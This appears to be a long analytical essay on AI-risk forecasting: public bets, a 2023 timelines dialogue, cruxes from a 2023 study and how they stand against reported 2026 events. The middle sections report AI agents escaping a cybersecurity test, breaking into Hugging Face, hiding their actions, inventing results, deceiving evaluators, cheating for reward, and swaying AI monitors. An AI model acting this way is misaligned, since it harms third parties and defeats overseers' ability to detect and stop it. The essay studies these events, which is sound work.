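- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes;
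- answer questions about a new novel;
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts;
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours;
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description;
- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize;
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar;
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize;
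- turn mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

If Brundage loses, he will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses, while Marcus risks only $2,000. Brundage therefore needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average. Marcus asked readers in a note not to infer his beliefs from the odds. They can't, because anyone who gave Brundage less than a 91% chance of winning should have accepted the bet.

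Brundage's position is unusually bold, and few other public forecasters of AI have risked as much of their reputation on so near a date. He needs AI to manage eight of the ten tasks, including at least one of the three at prize level. At one point, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. Someone who gave him 91% will score 2.4 bits higher than those forecasters if he wins and about 3.2 bits lower if he loses.

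The bet has nearly 15 months left, and the judges may take months more to decide. They may need their broad discretion, because they must assess what is technically feasible at modest cost, even for tasks that nobody has tried to make AI do, and because people will disagree about whether a book deserves a Pulitzer.

Marcus and Brundage both have reservations about rapid AI progress, so they do not represent opposing camps on the danger of AI. Brundage expects very rapid progress but is unsure that it is desirable, and thinks there should be "brakes". Marcus worries about rapid progress unless researchers make similar progress on alignment.

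Another bet ends this year. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt puts his chance of winning at about 25%, while his opponent, Marcus (not Gary Marcus), puts it at about 4%. One criterion is whether Nvidia's data center revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

If there is no crash, Marcus will score about 0.36 bits higher than Remmelt. A crash would put Remmelt 2.6 bits ahead. Both expect AI to develop more gradually than *AI 2027* predicts, but they disagree about whether AI products will keep selling. In the comments on their bet, two readers found that they disagreed about jobs. One expected US unemployment of about 4% in 2027 and the other more than 6%, and they discussed a bet on whether it would exceed 8%.

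### The 2023 dialogue on timelines

Ajeya Cotra, who had helped Christiano and Yudkowsky look for bets in 2021, tried a different method in 2023. She, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, spent three hours discussing when AI would be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs. Cotra, Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI Timelines* gives median estimates of 4 years for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil.

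Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed partly about how to allow for delay. Erdil thought everything takes longer than planned, often by a multiple of the original estimate. Kokotajlo thought this was true of plans made of imagined steps, but not of extrapolated trends, so he would add about three years. Erdil also gave only a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think the models that forecast AI from computing power had captured most of what mattered.

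Erdil, Cotra and Kokotajlo found one good crux, which was whether an AI trained on some kinds of video games could quickly learn a completely new kind. If it could, Erdil said he would move his forecast for powerful AI substantially earlier, and Cotra would move hers toward Kokotajlo's. But neither Erdil nor Cotra expected this ability to improve much within a few years, so they could not bet against each other on it. Kokotajlo did not think powerful AI depended on it.

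Kokotajlo then wrote a six-stage scenario, and for each stage, each forecaster gave a probability of AGI by 2027 if events had followed the scenario up to that point.

| Stage reached | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a better model that can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Mid-2024: a popular general-purpose agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Early 2025: a bigger model that plays some games on its first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
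| Mid-2025: millions use it as a coworker, and AI researchers become twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: AI does nearly all the research at its developer | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| Mid-2026: superintelligent AGI | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil starts at 44 percentage points and grows to 60 by the fourth stage, because the same events convince Kokotajlo faster. It disappears only at the fifth stage, about six months before the end of the story.

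Even that agreement depended on an ambiguous phrase. Erdil's estimate rose from 30% to 95% because he read the phrase to mean that the AI was doing all the work of running a laboratory. He said that if it did only the research, he might raise his estimate slightly or not at all. One participant warned that the stages were too vague for anyone to judge whether they had happened.

Superintelligence did not arrive on the scenario's schedule, but this is weak evidence about Kokotajlo's forecasting, because he later explained that he had meant the scenario as a thought experiment. His median forecast for AGI was 2027.

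Erdil's description of his median world is easier to check, and AI has moved faster than he described. He thought AI might win a mathematical olympiad gold in five years, and it took less than two. He expected individual AI companies to reach annual revenue of around $30 billion in ten years. A reader who later reviewed the dialogue noted that OpenAI had made $4 billion in 2024. If AI revenue kept tripling every year, the reader wrote, OpenAI would reach about $30 billion in 2026, three years after the dialogue. Erdil found the revenue point particularly striking and cut his median from 40 years to 30, though AI's ability to stay coherent over long tasks had not similarly surprised him.

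Cotra shortened her timeline too, because AI agents improved on tasks lasting a few hours almost twice as fast as she had expected. But she had expected to have a useful assistant that could book flights and shop by the end of 2024, and she didn't, which she counted as some evidence for a later date. Kokotajlo thought such assistants would appear only a year or two before superintelligence, so their absence barely affected his view. By late 2025 his median had moved later, to 2030, although he was using a somewhat different definition.

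Kokotajlo and Erdil later identified a more personal test. Kokotajlo does not write code, so he would need engineers to carry out his ideas for machine learning experiments. By his account, he expected AI to be able to replace those engineers within four years, and Erdil did not expect it within 15. Each would move toward the other's view if his own forecast turned out to be wrong. Kokotajlo's forecast has a clear deadline, though he would also judge whether the AI was good enough.

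### Mostly disagreements about speed

Most of the differences that these people turned into numbers concern how fast AI will improve or how much it will change the economy.

| Event | More likely or sooner | Less likely or later | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| US output per person 15% above its peak by end of 2033 | MacAskill, Albanie, Cohen | Moll, Ho | Growth |
| Eight of ten tasks by end of 2027 | Brundage | Gary Marcus | Speed of progress |
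| AI market crash by end of 2026 | Remmelt | Marcus (the forum writer) | Business |
| AI able to do 99% of remote jobs | Kokotajlo | Cotra, then Erdil | Speed of progress |
| Strong AGI within a decade | *AI 2027* authors | Kapoor, Narayanan | Speed of progress |

Some disagreements bear more directly on how dangerous AI is. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI could keep itself running and growing if every human died. She thinks this is nearly imminent, and he thinks it may never happen. An AI that still needed people to run power stations and chip factories would have a practical reason to keep them alive, so this ability matters more to the risk of extinction than a high score in mathematics does. But whether an AI could do without people is a separate question from whether it would want to.

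In the joint statement, the two sides disagree about safety. Kapoor and Narayanan think that other ways of controlling AI will help manage its effects even if alignment remains unsolved. *AI 2027* agrees about weaker systems but predicts that those controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Evidence that the controls work on today's AI would not settle this, because both sides expect them to help. Their predictions differ only for systems so capable that a failed test could be a catastrophe if *AI 2027* is right.

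## How the cruxes named in 2023 stand in 2026

Most of the 2023 cruxes have deadlines around 2030, so it is too early to score them. But in 2026, AI developers and evaluators reported several events that closely resemble them. The study's participants had said in advance how such events would change their risk estimates.

### METR's finding on rogue deployments

The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar project would find that the most advanced models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown "in the wild". The full resolution rule that Rosenberg and colleagues published is stricter. Models must produce detailed, workable plans for copying themselves without direct human help, gather the resources they need to run, and resist attempts to shut them down outside a controlled environment. Evaluators must observe this in real conditions or close simulations, and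 they decide what counts as effective.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined a closely related question, whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

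That conclusion does not meet the 2023 condition. "Plausibly" is weaker than a finding that models have the ability, and a deployment that is not robust might not survive a determined attempt to stop it. METR also studied agents inside the companies that built them, while the crux is about models that have left a controlled environment. But the assessment ended in March 2026, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, and evaluators have until the end of 2030 to reach the stronger conclusion.

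Some people have overstated the finding. The podcast host Robert Wiblin wrote that AI models "now have" the means, motive and opportunity to start minimal rogue deployments in pursuit of their own goals, such as acquiring more computing power. When METR restated the finding in June, in its *Progress Report* (2026), it kept the word "plausibly". METR's definition of a rogue deployment also doesn't require the agents to have their own goals. Someone who knew only Wiblin's version would think the crux was much closer to being resolved.

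The companies also had some control over what METR published. Any of them could withdraw silently before approving the release of its private information, and they could remove details from the public report. METR acknowledged that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions, which it stands by. If a company withdrew from a later assessment because the results were alarming, the crux could resolve to no just because nobody published those results.

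### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The Indian Express reported in *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that the agents had been breaking into systems unnoticed for two months and had also gained access to computers inside OpenAI. OpenAI called the episode the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization".

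Other evaluators and companies reported similar behavior. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* described a British safety evaluation in which agents running on the two companies' models took unauthorized actions online. METR's risk report had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In some, agents escaped from test environments, invented results or tried to hide what they had done.

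The table compares the parts of the 2023 condition with the closest of these findings and events.

| Part of the condition | Closest finding or event | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replicating without human help | METR: agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments | Whether models can plan and carry out their own copying |
| Acquiring resources | The Indian Express: OpenAI's agents gained access to computers at two companies | Whether an evaluator would call this effective |
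| Evading shutdown | The Indian Express: the agents went unrecognized for two months | Whether they could survive an attempt to stop them |

The last row is the weakest match, and accounts of what OpenAI knew differ. Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* reports that Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an investigation, wrote to OpenAI that the company had learned of the agents' behavior and let them keep working for weeks. If he is right, nobody tried to shut the agents down, so they had no shutdown to evade. If OpenAI did not know, the agents evaded detection, which is worrying but is not what the crux describes.

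METR's outside investigation has not filled all the gaps. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI set the terms, limited the investigation to the week of the attack on Hugging Face, and allowed the investigators into its offices for only a few days. METR used AI models to help analyze the evidence, and its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said that the agents' own reasoning often swayed this analysis, which he called "very credulous".

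### Shutting down an AI that seeks power

The break-in comes closer to meeting one of the skeptics' top cruxes, which was whether, by 2030, developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million to develop, after it displayed power-seeking behavior. Rosenberg and colleagues listed hacking without human direction among the behaviors that would count.

OpenAI's agents clearly seem to meet that part. The cost condition is also easy to meet, since even GPT-4 probably cost several times that much to train. The phrase "disable or destroy an AI system" is harder to apply. If a company stops a group of agents but continues to use the model that ran them, a concerned forecaster could say it disabled a system, while a skeptic could say it ended a test. The question's wording doesn't settle this and doesn't specify who would decide.

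If the answer is yes, a forecaster who gave the concerned group's median of 30% will score about 2.6 bits higher than one who gave the skeptics' median of 5%. But the skeptics said a yes would raise their median estimate of existential catastrophe only to 0.20%.

A new law could make the question easier to resolve but less informative. Days after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act". Henrys explains in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", when a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend. The 2023 question counts shutdowns ordered by a regulator, so if the bill became law, a yes might reflect officials' caution as much as AI behavior.

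Another question in the study was whether a leading model would demonstrate "sustained deception of human experts". The concerned group gave this a 15% chance and the skeptics 5%. Two months is certainly sustained, and the agents tried to keep their plans secret. But experts who are not watching closely can miss something without being deceived, so the two camps could disagree about the answer to this question too.

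### The skeptics' questions about lethal technology

The skeptics' two highest-ranked cruxes can't resolve before 2030, because each depends on a survey of superforecasters planned for that year. The first concerns their views of extinction from AI. The second resolves yes only if a panel of the 20 most accurate superforecasters gives at least a 90% chance that a technology capable of causing human extinction will exist by 2100.

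Evidence that AI is dangerous can accumulate without bearing much on that second question. In November 2026, Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) reported on tests by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government. Investigators got four popular chatbots to produce information that could help someone plan a terrorist attack, although the chatbots had refused at first. OpenAI replied that the investigators had used an older version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved the safeguards. The tests are a serious sign of possible misuse, but an attack on infrastructure is very far from extinction, and many skeptics considered killing everyone the hardest step.

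The 2026 incidents are also far below the study's thresholds for a "warning shot". One question set the threshold at more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage caused by AI within three days. Accounts of the Hugging Face break-in describe compromised servers and exposed data, which would have to be extraordinarily costly to reach $10 billion.

People might still disagree about whether AI had caused even a much larger event. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) reports that in November, two senators listed rogue AI disrupting banking services among recent incidents. The day before, the top US homeland security official had blamed aging computers for a separate run of technology outages, including one at a major bank. Under the study's more detailed question on warning shots, an event counts only if more than 80% of a panel of researchers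 agree that it would not have reached the threshold without AI developed after 2022.

### The concerned camp's questions about alignment

The concerned group's top crux depends on whether at least three of five named alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda and Richard Ngo) halve their risk estimates. The question does not record their starting estimates. If one of them went from 20% in 2023 to 40% after the 2026 incidents and back to 20% in 2029, they could truthfully say they had halved their estimate, although they would be no less worried than in 2023.

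A theoretical solution to alignment, which would most reassure the concerned group, still seemed distant in late 2025, when even the rival teams behind *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* agreed that the problem was unsolved. Misbehavior by agents in 2026 gives the group little reason to expect a solution soon, though it doesn't rule one out, because developers might know how to align a model in principle and still fail to do it.

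The group also considered a more practical question. Its median estimate of the risk of catastrophe would fall to 8% if someone built a capable language model that would never describe violence, whatever a user typed, and could support this with robust theoretical reasoning. Several participants cared mainly about the theoretical reasoning, since it would mean that researchers understood these models much better. The safeguard failures in the Government Accountability Office's chatbot tests suggest that commercial models were still well short of this standard.

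Political developments may reassure the concerned group more than research does. The group's median risk estimate would fall to 9% if governments enforced an international pause on AI development for at least six months by 2030. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for a coordinated slowdown, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences*, but that is still far short of an enforced agreement between governments.

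### A badly secured test or an early loss of control

Optimists can reasonably read the Hugging Face break-in as a test that went wrong. The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, and according to The Decoder, OpenAI first said they broke in to steal solutions to a benchmark. On this reading, a company trained agents to attack computers and failed to contain them, so the remedy is better security. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects that the word "rogue" is an unhelpful anthropomorphism and obscures more important issues. But the article doesn't dismiss the danger, and it covers researchers' growing calls for a slowdown.

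Pessimists can draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. If agents broke into another company just to do better on a test, they became dangerous without having a hostile goal. This is close to what the concerned group meant by instrumental convergence, since unauthorized access and secrecy can both help an agent with an ordinary task.

Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* attributes the behavior to a common training method. Developers give a model a task whose answer a program can check and reinforce every attempt that reaches the right answer, so a model that cheats successfully gets the same reward as one that does the work. A skeptic may see this as a flaw that developers can fix, while a concerned researcher may doubt that they can fix it in time, since the same method produced much of AI's recent progress.

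The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate what safeguards were active, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the misbehavior came from particular training. The answers could help to decide between the two readings. Each side could also publish a forecast now of whether agents will stop breaking out once companies secure their tests properly. It would support the optimists if they stop, and the pessimists if more capable agents keep finding ways out.

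Human supervision may be harder to restore than the optimistic reading assumes. METR's president, Chris Painter, stressed to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed from AI systems (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). He also said that agents work too fast, and do too much, for people to supervise them in detail, so companies use AI to monitor AI (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). METR's trouble with its own credulous AI analysis is a reason to worry about relying on AI monitors.

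### Whether people changed their minds as they had predicted

Public reactions to the incidents can't show whether the 2023 participants changed their minds, because the study kept them anonymous. Hindustan Times reports that in September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. We would need to know his earlier view to tell whether he had updated. In his published reaction, Kokotajlo complained about the lack of oversight and licensing but gave no probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel doesn't show whether the 2023 participants changed their minds either, because it asked different people about a different kind of catastrophe.

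The changes that participants predicted were also small. We can estimate how much a near miss should change participants' forecasts from the coherence rule and the group medians, although these medians come from different people. Skeptics' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 1% if METR reached the full conclusion by 2030 and 0.1% if it did not. If the 2026 events persuade a skeptic that the chance of METR reaching it is 20% instead of 1%, the skeptic's overall estimate of catastrophe should rise from about 0.11% to 0.28% (0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.1%).

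For the concerned group, the same conditional estimates were 25% and 22.78%. If a concerned participant raised their forecast of the METR finding from 25% to 50%, their estimate of catastrophe would rise by only about half a percentage point. Both groups could therefore respond exactly as they had said they would, and an outside observer would hardly notice the change in their forecasts.

People may also be poor at predicting their own reactions. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that concerned participants often expected particular policies to barely change their views. Yet during the same two months, a few of them cut their estimates substantially because governments had started to pay attention. The political response in 2026 could also lower estimates, partly offsetting any alarm about the incidents.

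Concerned participants were even less consistent on the question about two deadly, escalating AI incidents. Their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe after such incidents was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. Since participants disagreed with each other and with their own earlier answers about what two disasters would mean, we should not expect a consistent reaction to a break-in.

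The skeptic James explained particularly clearly why a yes on the METR question would not worry him. He pointed out that a yes required only that an AI be able to act in the wild, not evidence that one had done so, and that it did not require harm to people or an AI that could improve itself. The Hugging Face agents did act outside their test, which weakens his first objection, but the others still hold. The proposed laws are some evidence that people are strengthening their safeguards, as he expected.

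Zoe, one of the concerned participants, would have taken a positive finding as a sign that the evaluators were good. That view is harder to share now, because two months passed before anyone recognized what OpenAI's agents were doing.

### Near misses

Small differences in wording could determine which camp gets credit for having predicted 2026 better. On the METR question, a panel's ruling on whether a borderline case counted as a yes would shift the comparison between the two medians by about 5 bits (from 4.6 in favor of one to 0.4 in favor of the other). That would change the relative weight of the two forecasters by a factor of 33, even though the facts about AI would be the same under either ruling.

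A stricter rule would prevent some of these arguments, but it would also cause more outcomes to be scored as "no". METR's 2026 finding probably surprised people who had given the full condition a 1% chance more than those who had given it 25%. But neither camp gets credit for the finding, because nobody had asked them to forecast a weaker version of the condition.

Forecasters could avoid this by giving probabilities for a series of increasingly serious findings. For example, they could forecast separately whether evaluators will conclude by a certain date that agents can start a rogue deployment, keep it running for a day while staff try to stop it, or keep it running for a month. Suppose a concerned forecaster had given the first finding a 60% chance by 2026 and a skeptic had given it 20%. If evaluators had clearly reported that finding, the concerned forecaster would have scored about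 1.6 bits better than the skeptic, even if evaluators never reported the other two.

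## Why the near-term predictions converge

In the 2022 tournament, the forecasters most and least concerned about AI largely agreed in their predictions for 45 shorter-run indicators. In 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky rejected most of the bets they considered. Seven explanations could account for this convergence, and more than one can be true. Some have much better evidence than others.

The amount of convergence also depends on how we measure it. Rosenberg and colleagues give AI's first olympiad gold medal as an example of agreement in the tournament, since the experts expected it in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035. The groups differed more in the probability they gave to a gold medal by 2025, although the five-year gap looks small beside their eightfold disagreement about extinction. The experts' probability was almost four times as high, so they outscored the superforecasters by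 1.9 bits when it happened.

### The arithmetic of a small forecast gap

Some convergence follows from arithmetic alone. Here is an invented illustration. A pessimist puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, and an optimist puts it at 0.1%. They agree about everything else, including that a certain event in the next few years has a 60% chance of happening if a catastrophe is coming and a 30% chance if not. Their forecasts of the event are:

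- pessimist: 20% × 60% + 80% × 30% = 36%
- optimist: 0.1% × 60% + 99.9% × 30% = 30.03%

So a 200-fold disagreement about catastrophe produces a difference of only six percentage points. To see why, call a person's risk estimate r, the chance of the event if a catastrophe is coming a, and its chance otherwise b. The forecast is r × a + (1 − r) × b, which equals b + r × (a − b). When we subtract one person's forecast from the other's, the first b cancels:

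forecast gap = gap in risk × (a − b)

Here, that is 19.9 points × 0.3, or about 6 points. Even if the event were certain before a catastrophe and impossible otherwise, the forecasts could differ by at most 19.9 points.

The outcome does not bring the two people together either.

| | Pessimist's risk estimate | Optimist's risk estimate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 0.1% | 19.9 |
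| If the event happens | 33% | 0.2% | 33.1 |
| If it does not | 12.5% | 0.06% | 12.4 |

If the event happens, both people double their odds of catastrophe, because they agree that the event is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. The pessimist's odds remain 250 times the optimist's, so the gap in log-odds (the logarithms of those odds) stays the same, although the gap in percentage points grows.

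Neither side also gains much credit from the outcome. The pessimist gains 0.26 bits if the event happens, and the optimist gains 0.13 bits if it does not. If the true probability is exactly 36%, the pessimist gains about 0.012 bits on average.

Even many such questions can provide only limited evidence, because the two people agree about what each event would mean. At most, the events together can reveal whether a catastrophe is coming. The optimist can gain at most log₂ (99.9 ÷ 80), or 0.32 bits, from the whole set. The pessimist could gain up to 7.6 bits, but only if the events made a catastrophe almost certain.

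### Forecast gaps that the rule cannot explain

The rule assumes that people differ only in their risk estimates. For a gap larger than the rule allows, they must disagree about how likely the event is if a catastrophe is coming, or how likely it is if one is not. We can check this with the two pairs of participants from the 2023 study whose forecasts appeared earlier, because each participant's answers imply both likelihoods.

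Yael gave a 31.5% chance that evaluators would find dangerous autonomous capabilities. Her answers imply that she put the chance at 42% if a catastrophe was coming and 28.4% if not. If Blake had accepted those likelihoods and disagreed with her only about the risk of catastrophe, Blake's forecast would have been 28.4%, but it was 15%. The difference in their risk estimates therefore explains about 3 points of the 16.5-point gap between their forecasts. If we use the likelihoods implied by Blake's answers instead, it explains only 0.3 points.

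Riley's and Claire's forecasts differ in the opposite direction from what the rule predicts. Riley gave a 20% chance that at least three of five alignment researchers would halve their risk estimates, and considered that more likely if no catastrophe was coming. Someone with Riley's likelihoods and Claire's very low risk estimate would have said 24%, but Claire said 1%.

These are only two pairs, but the group medians show a similar pattern. At the start of the study, the camps' median risk estimates were 25% and 0.1%, so under the rule no forecast gap could exceed 24.9 points. Rosenberg and colleagues' published tables include 36 questions that resolve by 2030, counting quick and detailed versions separately. The camps' medians were within 10 points of each other on half of these questions, but more than 35 points apart on four.

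The concerned group gave the higher median on 29 of the 36 questions. Many of the 29 were about events that would be bad news, but others were about events that would reassure the group, such as an enforced international pause, a sharp fall in AI investment and an international safety body. If the camps had agreed on the likelihoods, the skeptics should have given the reassuring events higher probabilities.

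One interpretation is that the concerned participants expected more of everything to happen by 2030, while the skeptics assumed that the world changes slowly. Another is that nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters, who may have learned to give low probabilities to unusual events with short deadlines. We cannot determine from the data which is right.

The arithmetic is certain, but it only explains why people can disagree about risk without disagreeing about near-term events. To find divergent predictions, forecasters should look for events whose likelihoods people dispute. They could ask each person for both likelihoods before writing a question, instead of guessing them from the person's risk estimate.

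### Both sides extrapolate the same trends

Yudkowsky offered a simpler explanation in 2021. He said he expected business as usual until the world ended abruptly, while Christiano expected smooth growth until the world ended smoothly. In his account, both knew the research on good forecasting and would extrapolate any straight-line trend for as long as it lasted, so their forecasts for the early years would be nearly identical.

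There is good evidence that forecasters behave this way. On a question about the price of computing power, a skeptic in the 2023 study (alias Eve) admitted to relying mostly on "crude estimates of current trends". Blake was also quite unfamiliar with the topic and invited corrections. Novices and experts can both start from the same published graph.

Forecasters also learn from each other. When Christiano and Yudkowsky first discussed an olympiad gold medal in 2021, Christiano put the chance by the end of 2025 below 4%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Yudkowsky said Christiano's low estimate for 2024 had probably shifted his own considered view toward it, but he gave his original figure because they were trying to compare independent judgments. Christiano later raised his estimate to 8%. This reduced the likelihood ratio favoring Yudkowsky if an AI won gold from at least 4 to 2, before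 anyone knew the result.

Shared trends seem to explain only part of the agreement in the 2023 forecasts. If they explained all of it, the camps should agree where there is a long record to extend and disagree where there is none. The medians were close on AI coding and very far apart on the US testing rule, which had no trend to extend. But they were identical on a theoretical solution to alignment, which had no trend either.

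This explanation suggests asking forecasters how often trends will break. Christiano thought that Yudkowsky overestimated this, and offered to choose a set of trends for which both men would estimate the chance of a break. New trends may also be useful, because people have to rely more on their theories when there is little data. Collecting forecasts before anyone sees anyone else's numbers would also help.

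### They disagree about systems that don't exist yet

Optimists and pessimists may agree about current AI and disagree only about what happens once AI passes some threshold of ability. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* follow this pattern on safety controls.

The futures that skeptics described in the 2023 study support this explanation. Many thought it more likely that AI would remain a tool, with effects like those of the internet. Others imagined capable agents kept under control by people or other AIs, or a gradual merging of humans and AI. Any of these futures could look the same as the concerned group's for the first few years.

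The questions closest to such a threshold did produce different forecasts. One was whether, by 2030, the computing power needed to match the best performance on a leading benchmark would fall by 99% within a single month. Participants tended to treat such a fall as a sign that AI had learned to improve itself. The median concerned participant gave it a 15% chance, and the median skeptic 2%. Nearly everyone agreed that it would be a bad sign, and Rosenberg and colleagues name it as one of the two questions that should bring the camps closer together.

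Another question was whether AI would create and deploy new AI software on its own. The medians were 10% and 2%. All but one participant would become more worried if it happened, and the other would not change their estimate.

These predictions clearly differ, but the answer to each question is most likely no, which would tell us little. If the sudden gain in efficiency happens, a forecaster at the concerned median will outscore one at the skeptical median by 2.9 bits. If it doesn't, the skeptic will gain about 0.2 bits. The two sides can therefore agree about the near term for years while seriously disagreeing about thresholds.

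The evidence for this explanation is good, although it comes mostly from what people say about their own views. The explanation implies that the best place to look for differing predictions is just before the disputed threshold. Forecasters could replace the hundredfold fall with smaller falls, such as threefold or tenfold, and ask how likely each would be without human researchers doing most of the work.

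### Skeptics spread the harm over centuries

Some skeptics expect much of what the concerned group fears, but later. In the 2023 study, their median date for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

Two groups can disagree widely about the risk from AI by 2100 and still make similar predictions for the next few years. The concerned group's median for severe harm before 2100 was 35%, and the skeptics' was 7.6%. If each group spread that risk evenly from 2023, the chance of such harm by 2030 would be about 3.8% for the concerned group and 0.7% for the skeptics, a gap of three percentage points. The gap would be even smaller if the concerned group expected most of the danger to come later, once AI was more powerful. Rosenberg and colleagues argue more generally that 2100 is so far away that news from before 2030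 may not contain enough information to make people agree.

Disagreement about when the dangerous period will come only partly explains why the near-term forecasts converge. The skeptics in this study expected powerful AI by 2100 about as confidently as the concerned group did, but they expected a long delay between its arrival and the dangerous period, so the two groups' near-term forecasts mostly agreed. If the skeptics had placed the danger centuries later because they expected slower progress today, those forecasts would have differed.

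The evidence that the camps disagree about timing is fairly strong, but whether this disagreement causes the near-term agreement is more of an inference.

Parts of the expected delay can be observed this decade. Forecasters could predict how long companies will take to let AI do a job unsupervised after it matches people on tests of that job. Two skeptics told Rosenberg and colleagues that they would revise their views on AI progress if AI could train on sensory data much as humans do, because they expected limited gains from training on text. Forecasters could turn that near-term event into a question too.

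### Broad distributions rule out little

A person who considers many futures possible will rarely make a forecast that conflicts sharply with someone else's. In the exchange that led to the olympiad bet, Yudkowsky wrote that he would not be surprised at all if AI met the challenge in 2024, after a run of shocking headlines in 2023. Christiano said this would surprise him at about the 1% level and asked Yudkowsky for numbers. Even Yudkowsky's 16% probability that AI would meet the challenge by the end of 2025 ruled out very little.

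Comparing medians hides differences of this kind. Suppose two people have the same median forecast for AI revenue in 2028. The first gives a 70% chance that revenue will stay near the trend, a 15% chance that it will be far above the trend, and a 15% chance that it will be far below. The second gives the same outcomes 40%, 30% and 30%. If revenue stays near the trend, the first person gains 0.81 bits. If it ends up far above or below, the second gains one bit. If the second person's probabilities are right, that person gains about 0.28 bits on average, more than 20 times as much as the pessimist gained in the earlier illustration.

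Forecasters lose points for a broad distribution only if they write down their probabilities. Christiano suggested a way to score this in 2021. If Yudkowsky gave each of five surprising events a 20% chance, Christiano gave each 5%, and none happened, Christiano would outscore Yudkowsky by about 1.2 bits (5 × log₂ (95 ÷ 80)).

In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky repeatedly declined to say which trend would break, which supports this explanation in his case. For the camps as a whole, it is closer to conjecture, because the published results mostly compare medians. The two groups on the 2026 panel gave nearly equal medians for the longest task AI could complete, but one group may still have thought ten hours far more likely than the other did. Organizers could check for such differences by comparing the camps' estimates for extreme results in the data they already have.

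### Questions that resolve cleanly often miss the dispute

Benchmark scores, prices and laws are easy to turn into questions that both sides can judge, but it is much harder to judge whether an AI has acquired its own goals or would keep obeying people if it could escape their control. A set of questions chosen because they are easy to settle will therefore include many that optimists and pessimists have little reason to disagree about.

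The camps in the 2023 study largely did not trust each other's experts, which makes it hard to ask about the real dispute and let experts judge the answer. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that a question is less likely to be a useful crux if it has no objective criteria and relies on people who clearly belong to one side.

McCaslin and colleagues found direct evidence that the choice of questions matters. The questions they built from interviews scored much higher with skeptics than popular platform questions did. But the scores measured changes of mind, not differences between forecasts.

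The Forecasting Research Institute argues that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question, however well chosen, would greatly reduce the disagreement, because if one existed they would already disagree less. This is persuasive when both people give the event the same probability, but not when their forecasts differ, as Alice's and Bob's did in the invented growth example. Real disputes may rarely be so simple, but such a question may exist even though eight weeks of searching did not find one. Rosenberg and colleagues list this as a possible reason for their result.

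The most promising questions are probably about behavior that evaluators can observe, such as whether an AI resists shutdown under specified conditions. Both camps would need to agree on the judges and discuss borderline cases before forecasting. Organizers could also test each question on a few people from each camp and keep it only if their forecasts differ and they agree about what a yes would mean.

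### They trust long theoretical arguments differently

The case for catastrophe usually has several steps. Suppose it has ten, and all of them must hold. Someone who gives each step an 85% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, reaches a risk of about 20%. To reach 0.1% the same way, another person would have to give each step 50%. If several of the steps could be checked soon, the two would have plenty to bet on, because they differ by 35 percentage points on each one.

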